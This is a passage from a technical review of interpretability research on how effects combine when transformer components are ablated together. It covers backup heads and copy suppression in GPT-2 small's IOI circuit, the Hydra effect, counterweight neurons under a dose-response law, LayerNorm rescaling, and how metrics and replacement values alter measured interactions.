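Heads 10.1 and 10.10 can read what 9.6 and 9.9 write, so their small interactions need another explanation, most likely the difference in scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure only the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", whereas conditional co-ablation counts changes to every token. Gong and colleagues found that the logit difference accounts for less than 1% of each backup head's measured effect. A head's effect could therefore grow a lot under conditional co-ablation but not in the logit difference, for instance if the head raises the logits of both names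 relative to all other words.

The replacement values also differ. Setting a name mover to zero removes its entire output, including any general preference for names, while substituting its output from a sentence with other names may preserve that preference. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with averages, random outputs from other prompts and random noise, and got scores between 0.961 and 0.974. The choice of replacement value alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, although none of these variants used matched sentences with three different names. Measuring each backup's growth with both scores on the same prompts would mostly settle the question.

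Inserting head 10.10's normal output into a run on a sentence with other names raises the logit difference by 0.48, but ablating the head in a normal run lowers the difference by only 0.11. Heimersheim and Nanda associate such a gap with an OR structure. But if 10.10 is redundant, the three name movers are not its backup, because ablating it has no larger effect when they are also ablated.

Head 11.2's interaction with the name movers depends on how many of them are removed. It is +0.01 with 9.9 alone and +0.60 with all three. The difference must come from the other two name movers or from higher-order terms, so a search that paired 11.2 only with 9.9, the strongest name mover, would have missed it.

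### Redundancy outside the IOI circuit

Documented backups exist only for the IOI circuit, so Gong and colleagues had to test their method differently on eight models from six other families. They used each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set and repeated random tokens as the task text. In all eight models, ablating these four heads together with the ten that the method ranked highest did more damage than ablating them with ten random heads, by factors ranging from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

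The average factor was 6.70, but a gradient-based ranking that never removes the primary set averaged 6.86. The test also measures the damage from joint ablation without subtracting the damage from each ablation alone, so a head that already matters in the intact model counts as much as a dormant one. The result is good evidence that the method finds heads relevant to induction, but it doesn't establish that those heads are redundant.

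Gong and colleagues ran a more direct test on GPT-2 small, using four primary sets and three kinds of prompt for each. They froze each head alone, measured how much repair was lost, and compared that loss with the head's score on separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so growth in effect is a weak guide to how much repair depends on a particular head.

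MLPs can overlap too, as MLPs 1 and 2 of GPT-2 small do in the task about the years of a war. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 does 0.37 units of damage, ablating MLP 2 does 0.52, and ablating both does 1.11, an interaction of +0.22. MLP 2 doesn't seem to rely on MLP 1, so the pair may be a case of overdetermination. Nobody has frozen MLP 2 to check whether its output changes when MLP 1 is missing.

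The largest reported excess comes from very small models. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten four-layer transformers to sort lists of up to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye selected components that ranked much higher by gradient size than by the damage from ablating them. Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating all of them together lowered it by 43.8. In one model, ablating them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

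Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but gets that figure by dividing the joint damage by the average single damage instead of the sum. Perfectly additive effects would also give a ratio of 14 if each model had 14 such components. The models averaged 3.5 attention heads of this kind, whose single damages would sum to about 11 points, so the joint damage is closer to four times the sum. Any MLPs in the group would lower the ratio further.

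A fourfold excess is still large, and most of these heads are in the same layer, which is consistent with parallel heads performing the same function. But choosing components because each has a small effect alone makes a super-additive result more likely. A list also counted as correct only if every number was in place, so small losses could leave accuracy unchanged until they accumulated, as with the error rates of the residual networks. The experiment shows that components that seem dispensable individually can be essential together, but it is weaker evidence for Ye's explanation that they compensate for one another.

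## Downstream components that oppose the signal removed

Ablating two components in series can do more damage than the sum of the separate ablations if the later component opposes the answer in proportion to the signal it receives. Ablating the earlier component removes both its signal and the opposition to it. The damage is therefore smaller than the signal's own contribution, and the model seems to have repaired itself.

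Suppose head A adds 10 units to the logit difference and a later component B acts as a counterweight, subtracting 4 in response, so the intact output is 6. Ablating A reduces the output to zero, which is 6 units of damage. Ablating B alone raises the output to 10, so its damage is −4. Ablating both also leaves zero, so the joint damage is 6. The interaction is the joint damage minus the two individual damages, or 6 − 6 − (−4) = +4. This agrees with the shared-path rule, since the path through A and B contributes −4.

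### Telling a counterweight from a backup

If A writes 10 units but ablating it causes only 6 units of damage, a researcher might conclude that a dormant backup supplied the other 4. This is easy to confuse with the case where a downstream component had been cancelling 4 of A's units and stopped when A was ablated, because the measured damage is the same.

| B is a | B's contribution, intact | B's contribution without A | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | I(A,B) |
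|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −4 | 0 | 6 | −4 | 6 | +4 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | +4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | +4 |

Ablating B alone improves the score if B is a counterweight and changes nothing if B is a dormant backup. Ablating A does the same damage in both cases, the interaction is the same, and freezing B at its intact output while ablating A raises the damage to 10 in both, so none of these results distinguishes the two.

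Removing only part of A's signal also helps distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on only when A falls below some threshold. If A writes 5 units instead of 10, the counterweight subtracts 2 instead of 4. The backup would do nothing unless 5 units was below its threshold.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair is the partial recovery of a behaviour after an ablation, within the same forward pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

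One study measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, with the final normalization scale held fixed. It also measured how much that logit dropped when the layer's output was replaced with its output on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger than the drop, even though ablation should have the larger effect because it removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures agreed poorly except in late layers.

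McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and measured the direct contribution of every layer after it. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, as layer 20 did when they ablated layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many later MLPs had been lowering the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

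The MLPs opposed the attention layer strongly when it contributed a lot and more weakly when it didn't. The growth in layer 20's contribution is harder to classify, because it could be a backup taking over or a response already present in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues describe these examples as largely anecdotal, and ablating one layer at a time does not measure interaction. They note that ablating several layers together would help show whether layer 20 only makes up for the lost logit or also replaces information that other layers need.

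### Copy suppression and opposing neurons

Later studies traced the opposition to individual components. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described how head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, a behavior they called copy suppression. On an IOI sentence, the name movers write "Mary" and head 10.7 suppresses it. If the name movers write less of "Mary", head 10.7 suppresses it less.

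In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found a similar pattern in MLP neurons. A few late neurons oppose the output of an earlier attention head, and this opposition weakens when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from unrelated text, rather than from other prompts for one narrow task. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

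They attributed another part of self-repair to layer normalization (LayerNorm). Removing a large output can shrink the residual stream, so the final normalization amplifies the remaining contributions. This repair doesn't require any later component to read the missing signal. It also amplifies the outputs of components that oppose the answer, so it helps only if the remaining contributions favour the answer on balance.

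### Negative name movers without an S-Inhibition head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions with opposing components directly in the IOI circuit. They ablated each of the four S-Inhibition heads, which steer the name movers toward "Mary", together with each of the two negative name movers, which oppose the name movers. All eight interactions were positive.

| Negative name mover | Damage, intact model | Damage without S-Inhibition head 8.6 | Interaction |
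|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −1.25 | −0.62 | +0.63 |
| 11.10 | −0.83 | −0.41 | +0.42 |

Ablating either head improves the logit difference, but only about half as much when head 8.6 is also ablated, so about half of their harmful effect depends on head 8.6. When all three name movers are ablated instead, the damage from ablating head 10.7 changes from −1.25 to +0.27, an interaction of +1.52, which means that head 10.7 goes from lowering the logit difference to slightly raising it.

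The same numbers show that ablating an upstream head alone can understate its importance when a downstream head opposes it. Ablating 8.6 in the intact model lowers the logit difference by 1.21. In a model without 10.7, ablating 8.6 would lower the logit difference by 1.21 + 0.63 = 1.84, so the single ablation captures only about two thirds of the unopposed effect.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

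An ordinary ablation compares the network only with and without the signal, so it can't show whether a later component switched on when the signal disappeared or had been responding to it all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore changed the signal in steps.

Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one. The analysis included only pairs that a model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model.

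In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing their activations with those from the partner statement reduced the score by 53% to 57%.

Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let h be half of its normal activation minus its partner activation. At dose λ, its activation is

m + λh

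If the neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on its false partner, then m is 5 and h is 3. For the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron at 8. A dose of 0 sets it to 5, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to 2, as if the statement were false.

Setting the neuron to any fixed value also corresponds to a dose. In this example, setting it to zero is a dose of −5/3, which reverses the signal and goes beyond any value the pair produces. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose that averages about 0 but can be far from 0 for a particular pair. With a random replacement, the dose also depends on which prompt the experimenter draws.

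At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of later directions. A direction here is a fixed vector that a component writes into the residual stream in varying amounts, and most of those they studied were the outputs of single MLP neurons. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the mirror-image dose. The resulting drop in the score is the direction's contribution, E. They found that it approximately follows a straight line:

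E(λ) = own + gain × λ

The first term, "own", is what the direction contributes at dose 0, when the core's signal is gone. The gain is how much the core's normal signal changes that contribution. A direction with a negative gain opposes the signal and is a counterweight, while one with a positive gain reinforces the signal and is what Ahmad and colleagues call a relay.

### Counterweights and relays in four models

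Before changing any doses, Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to choose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero.

| Model | Directions the core can influence | Counterweights | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 |
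| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 |
| All | 81 | 52 | 16 |

Of the remaining 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not be typical of later components, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions by the words they affect.

They present the 68 directions as following the law, but the test behind that count checks only whether the gain differs from zero, not whether the response is a straight line. The evidence for a straight line comes from fitting each line at doses 1, 0 and −1, then measuring the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was about 9% of a direction's range. The lines explained 65% of the variation at the new doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and 90% to 91% in Qwen and Llama.

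These predictions required separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the line predicted worse in Mistral than an average did. Even with separate intercepts, the line for one strong Mistral counterweight predicted the new doses no better than its average did.

The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so they test the response's smoothness more than its linearity. A curve through the same three points reduced the squared error to about a sixth of the line's, so the response is measurably curved, though adding a curved term hardly changed the gains. This pattern poorly fits a component that stays inactive until the signal has almost disappeared, but it may be compatible with one that activates gradually.

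Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay close to their lines. Ahmad and colleagues therefore claim the law only for doses from −1 to 1. Many ordinary ablations fall outside that range. In GPT-2 small, replacing the output of name mover 9.6 with its average gave a dose outside the range for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9.

They also tested whether the strength of a gain could be predicted from the models' weights, by comparing the vector that the core writes with the vectors that each direction reads. Closer alignment went with larger gains in all four models, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. But alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicted a direction's ordinary effect on the verdict about as well as it predicted the gain.

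### From the gain to an interaction

The law implies a value for the interaction between the core and a later direction r. The derivation below is not a published result. Let Y(λ) be the score with the core at dose λ. Ablating the core means moving it from dose 1 to dose 0.

D(core) = Y(1) − Y(0)

D(r) = E(1) = own + gain

D(core and r) = Y(1) − [Y(0) − E(0)] = D(core) + own

I(core, r) = own − (own + gain) = −gain

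A counterweight has a negative gain, so its interaction with the core is positive. A relay, like a link in a helpful chain, has a positive gain and therefore a negative interaction with the core.

The derivation uses Ahmad and colleagues' procedure, which recalculates the replacement value for r at every dose. An ordinary ablation uses the same replacement value whether or not the core is intact. If that value comes from an unaltered run on the partner statement, it still includes the partner's share of the core's signal. The contribution of r at dose 0 is then own + gain/2, and the interaction has the same sign as in the derivation but shrinks to −gain/2.

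The table shows one neuron per model, chosen from those that fit the law best. Contributions are averages over true and false statements. The contributions at dose 0 come from the fitted lines, and the others were measured.

| Model | Contribution at dose 1 | At dose 0 | At dose −1 | Gain | Derived interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.07 | −0.22 | +0.54 | −0.73 | +0.73 |
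| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.87 | −1.79 | −0.51 | −1.16 | +1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.76 | −0.39 | +0.04 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

At dose 0, all four neurons still oppose the verdict, but less than before. This weaker opposition reduces the damage from ablating the core, but none of the neurons takes over the core's function. They begin to support the right verdict only when the core carries the opposite signal, and the Qwen neuron does so only beyond dose −1, where the law no longer holds.

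Roughly a third of the 52 counterweights have a positive fitted contribution at dose 0. One Mistral neuron, for example, has an own term of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is almost zero in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. An experimenter who compared only those two states would call it a dormant backup. Under the law, it is a counterweight whose opposition happens to cancel its own support. Both descriptions can fit the same component, and the gain alone doesn't distinguish released opposition from new support.

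### The same test on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They used 300 pairs of IOI sentences with the two names swapped. Of the ten later heads they tested, seven followed the law, and all seven had negative gains. This time they required a nearly linear response as well as a reliable gain.

Six of the later heads are among the eight documented backups, and another is head 10.7. The gains of these seven heads can be compared with the interactions Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured when they ablated all three name movers.

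| Head | Gain | Follows the law | Measured interaction with the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | Yes | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | Yes | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | Yes | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Yes | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | Yes | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | −0.012 | No | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.004 | No | +0.02 |

The three heads with the strongest gains also have the largest interactions, in the same order. This agreement supports the law because the two groups used different prompts and ablations. The sizes don't match, which is unsurprising because Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated name mover 10.0 and took replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names.

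The other two heads that follow the law are 11.6, with a gain of −0.058, and name mover 10.0, with a gain of −0.055. The negative gain of 10.0 means that the head contributes more when 9.6 and 9.9 contribute less, which is what researchers usually mean by a backup. It doesn't mean that the head opposes the answer overall, because 10.0 copies "Mary" to the output.

The tenth head, 11.10, is the other negative name mover. As the dose changed, its contribution first fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it responds to the core mainly through 10.7, whose response is nonlinear. When they controlled 10.7 together with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and its gain almost quadrupled. The two heads are thus partly in series, and the response of 10.7 changes the input to 11.10.

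The count of seven isn't very stable. Leaving out the dose 1 measurements removes two heads from the list and adds one that the core can't influence. With the reference method that Ahmad and colleagues used for the four larger models, all ten heads have reliable gains. But the large gain of 10.7 is clear and fits the earlier account of copy suppression.

### One mechanism or several

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, a gain that is present before any ablation. On their account, ablation only removes the signal that downstream components were already opposing, without recruiting anything new.

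The gradual response is good evidence for this account on the true-or-false task. The counterweights also appear in all four models before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning didn't create them. The account may also explain some of the noise. A replacement drawn from a statement with the same verdict keeps the core near dose 1 and changes little, while one from a statement with the opposite verdict puts it near −1. The same counterweight therefore seems to repair a lot on some draws and almost nothing on others.

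Other work suggests that components often oppose each other. According to Ahmad and colleagues, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) shows that layers reduce the effect of the layers just before them. They also cite Oskin's finding that, in 18 models, the output opposing the predicted token is typically seven times as large as the output supporting it.

The evidence for a single mechanism is much weaker than the evidence for counterweights. In their main experiments, Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one position in the text, using directions they chose for their connection to truth and falsity. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that doesn't respond to the core in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. The results also don't establish how the response works inside the network, for example whether a direction's own activation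 changes or later components use its output differently.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The law groups a neuron that stops opposing the answer with a head that starts supporting it, because both have negative gains. Anyone who wants to know what the model does after an ablation needs to separate these cases. In Gong and colleagues' tests on the IOI circuit, for example, the backups as a group already supported the answer in the intact model, so they didn't compensate only by ceasing to oppose it.

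### How much LayerNorm explains

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether rescaling could explain their results. They measured the size of the final residual stream at each dose, using 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. For one strong counterweight per model, they calculated that the change in scale could account for at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution, and at most 0.6% at a dose of −1. In half of the cases, rescaling would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

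This rules out rescaling as the main cause of those changes, but it doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's claim about LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which can shrink the stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with the opposite one, which often left the stream about the same size or made it larger. They say their limit doesn't apply to deletion.

The two studies also measure rescaling's share of different totals, the change in one component and the recovery of the whole model. Suppose a head contributes 1 unit of an 11-unit logit difference, and ablating it shrinks the stream enough to raise every other contribution by 3%. A component that contributes 0.5 units gains only 0.015, so a study of that component would find rescaling trivial. But the remaining 10 units together gain 0.3, which restores 30% of what the head contributed. Rescaling can therefore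 explain very little of the change in any one counterweight and still account for a substantial share of the model's recovery. An experimenter can measure that share by repeating the ablation with the normalization scale frozen at its intact value, a control that Ahmad and colleagues recommend for any version of their test that deletes the core.

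## How the metric, the replacement value and the prompts change the result

Whether the effects of two ablations add depends on how the experimenter measures them as well as on how the components are wired. The same pair can be additive, sub-additive or super-additive depending on the metric, the value that replaces the ablated output and the prompts.

### The scale of the score

In a serial chain, each cut leaves a fraction of the signal, and the fractions multiply. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the effects of the cuts are sub-additive in the raw score but additive in its logarithm. The effects of cutting parallel paths are additive in the raw score but not in its logarithm. The table compares two networks, each with an intact output of 10.

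| Network | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction, raw score | Interaction, natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain that keeps 50% after cutting A and 20% after cutting B | 5 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Parallel paths worth 4 and 5, with 1 from elsewhere | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | +1.10 |

Common scores for language models differ in this way. In the earlier example of a choice between two tokens, two parallel paths each add 3 to the right token's logit lead. Their effects are additive in the logits, super-additive in the loss and strongly sub-additive in the odds. The odds are 403 to 1 with both paths, 20 to 1 with either one and 1 to 1 with neither. Removing either path therefore lowers the odds almost as much as removing both, as it would in a serial chain.

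Epidemiologists also have to choose a scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale or both. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends the multiplicative scale when risk factors act in successive stages. For networks, the logit difference is the natural scale for parallel paths because their outputs add in the logits. A log scale would suit chains, but a logit difference has no logarithm when it is zero or negative.

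Some interactions remain on any scale that preserves the order of the results. If each of two cuts does damage both on its own and after the other, some such scale makes the pair exactly additive. No such scale exists for a complete AND or OR gate, where one of the cuts has an effect only before or only after the other, or for a pair in which an effect changes sign. For example, backup head 11.2 lowers the average logit difference in the intact model but raises it once the name movers are gone, and it would do so on any scale that keeps the averages in the same order.

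### Accuracy, floors and ceilings

Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so it can make additive paths look like either kind of gate. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the rest of the model adds a fixed amount.

| Rest of the model | Intact lead | Lead without A or without B | Lead without both | Accuracy lost: A, B, both | Apparent wiring |
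|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | A and B irrelevant |
| −1 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 0, 0, 100% | Redundant (OR) |
| −4 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 100%, 100%, 100% | Serial (AND) |

The logit effects are additive in every row. In the last row, either cut alone reduces accuracy to chance level, which is close to zero when the model chooses among some 50,000 tokens, so the second cut can't reduce it further. Real prompts have different leads, so accuracy measured over many prompts mixes the cases in the three rows.

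Probability has the same problem in a smoother form. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a psychology paper, gives an exact rule for ratings on a scale with a top and a bottom. Two influences that add on the underlying scale look super-additive if all the values lie below the rating scale's midpoint and sub-additive if all lie above it. Ablation removes influences, so damage shows the reverse pattern, sub-additive below the midpoint and super-additive above it. In the two-token example, cutting both paths lowers the probability of the right token from 99.8% to 50%, and the interaction is +40.8 percentage points. If the intact lead were −2 instead of 6, the interaction would be −10.6 points. When the values fall on both sides of the midpoint, the sign has to be worked out case by case.

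*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On a copying task it scored 99.5%, but the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. That probability could therefore fall a lot before the model's answers changed.

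Huang recommends log-probability because it keeps changing in both situations, which makes it more sensitive than accuracy. It is not additive either, because it falls almost one for one with the logit lead when the right answer is very unlikely but hardly moves when the right answer is nearly certain.

Other models show similar gaps between scores. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating the selected heads shrank the logit difference but left the top answer essentially unchanged, both for OLMoE on the IOI task and for OLMo on the task about years. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), a single ablation in Pythia 1B moved the average logit of the target token by 52.5 standard deviations but the loss by only 1.95. An ablation in OLMo cut accuracy from 1% to 0.25%, a fourfold drop but a change of less than one percentage point.

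### Noising, denoising and INT

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain why noising and denoising the same component can give different results. The explanation uses a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and a component M, where "clean M" means M's output on the clean prompt.

noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with corrupted M)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with clean M) − Y(corrupted run)

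INT = noising effect − denoising effect

The noising effect is the damage D(M) when the replacement comes from the corrupted prompt. INT, the mediated interaction, measures how much the effect of M depends on whether the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt.

INT is closely related to the interaction I(A,B). The bypass is everything that reaches the residual stream without going through M, namely the other heads in M's layer and the stream that enters that layer. Ablating only the bypass gives the corrupted run with clean M, and ablating M as well gives the corrupted run.

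I(M, bypass) = Y(clean run with corrupted M) + Y(corrupted run with clean M) − Y(clean run) − Y(corrupted run) = −INT

The two quantities are equal in size but opposite in sign, which is easy to overlook when comparing papers. The table shows both for sender A in the three gates, with sender B as the bypass.

| Gate | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | INT | I(A, bypass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
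| ADDER, A supplies 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 10 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| OR | 0 | 10 | −10 | +10 |

In the IOI circuit, the two effects can differ enough to reverse a conclusion.

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

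Noising name mover 9.6 improves the score, so a ranking by damage puts it 142nd of the 144 heads, but denoising ranks it second. Part of the reason is probably that head 10.7 suppresses a name by attending to it in the text, and the corrupted sentence doesn't contain "Mary", so 10.7 can't counteract the name movers' output.

Ranking by denoising fails differently, by placing most of the early heads that detect a repeated name too low. Induction head 5.5, for example, passes later heads information about which name occurs twice, which is of little use in a sentence that otherwise has no repeated name. Noising places all nine of these early heads in the top 26, while denoising places only 5.5 there, at rank 19.

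The sign of INT doesn't show which other components a component interacts with, because the bypass combines many signals. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have a positive INT, but 5.5 interacts negatively with the S-Inhibition heads and 10.7 interacts positively with them.

### What limits the size of INT

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of INT:

|INT| ≤ (distance M moves) × (distance the bypass moves) × (greatest curvature)

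The distances measure how far each output moves when the corrupted prompt replaces the clean one. The curvature describes how the score bends as a function of the residual stream in the region between the four runs. If the score responds linearly in that region, INT is zero however far the outputs move.

For example, suppose the score is a query times a key, both equal to 1 on the clean prompt. If the corrupted prompt reduces both to 0, then INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If it reduces both only to 0.5, then INT is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. Halving the distance between the clean and corrupted values halves the effect of noising either component alone but quarters INT, so smaller changes to a prompt make components look more independent.

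INT is zero for every component of a linear network, but two serial components of that network can still have a non-zero I(A,B). Calculating INT involves setting the component and its bypass separately, so neither can influence the other. A non-zero INT therefore shows nonlinearity, unlike a non-zero I(A,B).

For a set of components, the joint damage has three parts:

D(set) = sum of denoising effects + sum of INTs + sum of all interactions among two or more members

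This gives 20 − 20 + 10 = 10 in the OR gate and 0 + 20 − 10 = 10 in the AND gate. Noising and denoising every component separately gives the first two parts but not the third.

### Close and distant prompts

Because INT grows with distance, the choice of corrupted prompt affects how well noising and denoising agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each method and calculated the rank correlation.

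| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Years of a war | First year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
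| Years of a war | First year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

High agreement doesn't mean that the closer prompt is better. When the two names are swapped, noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, although head 5.5 ranks second with three unrelated names. This is probably because a swap leaves the repeated name in the same position in the sentence, so the induction heads produce nearly the same output on both prompts and replacing it changes little.

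INT also depends on the kind of model. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the model's circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of dimensions, and each operation reads only the variables it uses, so most signals cannot interact. A method that recovers circuits in compiled models has therefore been tested on few interactions of the kind found in trained models.

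Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit preserved more of the full model's logit difference when the sentence mentioned the repeated name first. The percentage preserved also varied widely between prompts. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

For the same reason, the result depends on whether an experimenter averages before or after dividing. Suppose the intact logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit alone gives 3.4 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 107%, while the average of the two ratios is 543%. Expressing an interaction in logit units rather than as a percentage of the intact score avoids this problem.

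### Ablating every head

Ablating more of GPT-2 small produces one of the clearest effects of interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this with the same 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts that they used to test pairs of heads.

| Heads ablated | Damage |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, on average and on 860 of the 1,000 sentences. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, so the interaction between the two groups was −2.52.

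The other heads thus push the output towards the right answer when the circuit is present and towards the wrong name when it is absent. Because the effect changes sign, no change of scale would make the effects of the two groups additive. A larger ablation also may not do more damage, even when every replacement comes from the same prompt.

### Zeros, averages and outputs from other prompts

Replacing a head's output with its average removes only the variation around that average, while replacing it with zero also removes the average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out.

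The choice of replacement value can decide whether two components appear to interact. Suppose A and B each write 5 units, 4 of which are the same on every prompt, and a later component passes on at most 8 units in total. The intact output is 8. Replacing either component with zero lowers the output to 5, and replacing both lowers it to 0, so the interaction is 8 − 3 − 3 = +2. Replacing either with its average of 4 gives the later component 9 units, and replacing both gives it 8, so the output stays at 8. Replacing with zero exposes the redundancy in the constant part because it removes that part, while replacing with the average keeps it.

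Miller and colleagues describe the choice of replacement value as part of the definition of the task. In their account, zeros suit a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, and averages suit one that only chooses which name. For example, one compiled program reports the share of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another prompt. Three automatic search methods recovered the known circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it with the same kind of replacement the methods used.

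Replacement values also add their own damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the new value gives later components false information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. On the IOI task, they compared each kind of replacement with that constant and with outputs from a matched prompt that uses different names.

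| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this replacement's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with a matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing therefore did about nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant. Li and Janson prove that spoofing accounts for all of the excess, because neither zero nor the best constant carries information about the prompt. They ablated one component at a time, so their figures don't measure how much spoofing changes an interaction. Spoofing could plausibly raise or lower an interaction, since two misleading signals may reinforce or cancel each other.

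The choice between zeros and averages matters less in some newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated selected units in seven models with both replacements. The two sets of performance drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, the average activations were close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads of Llama-3.1-8B and likewise found similar losses on school mathematics problems, 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages. The choice matters most in GPT-2, the model used for most published interaction measurements.

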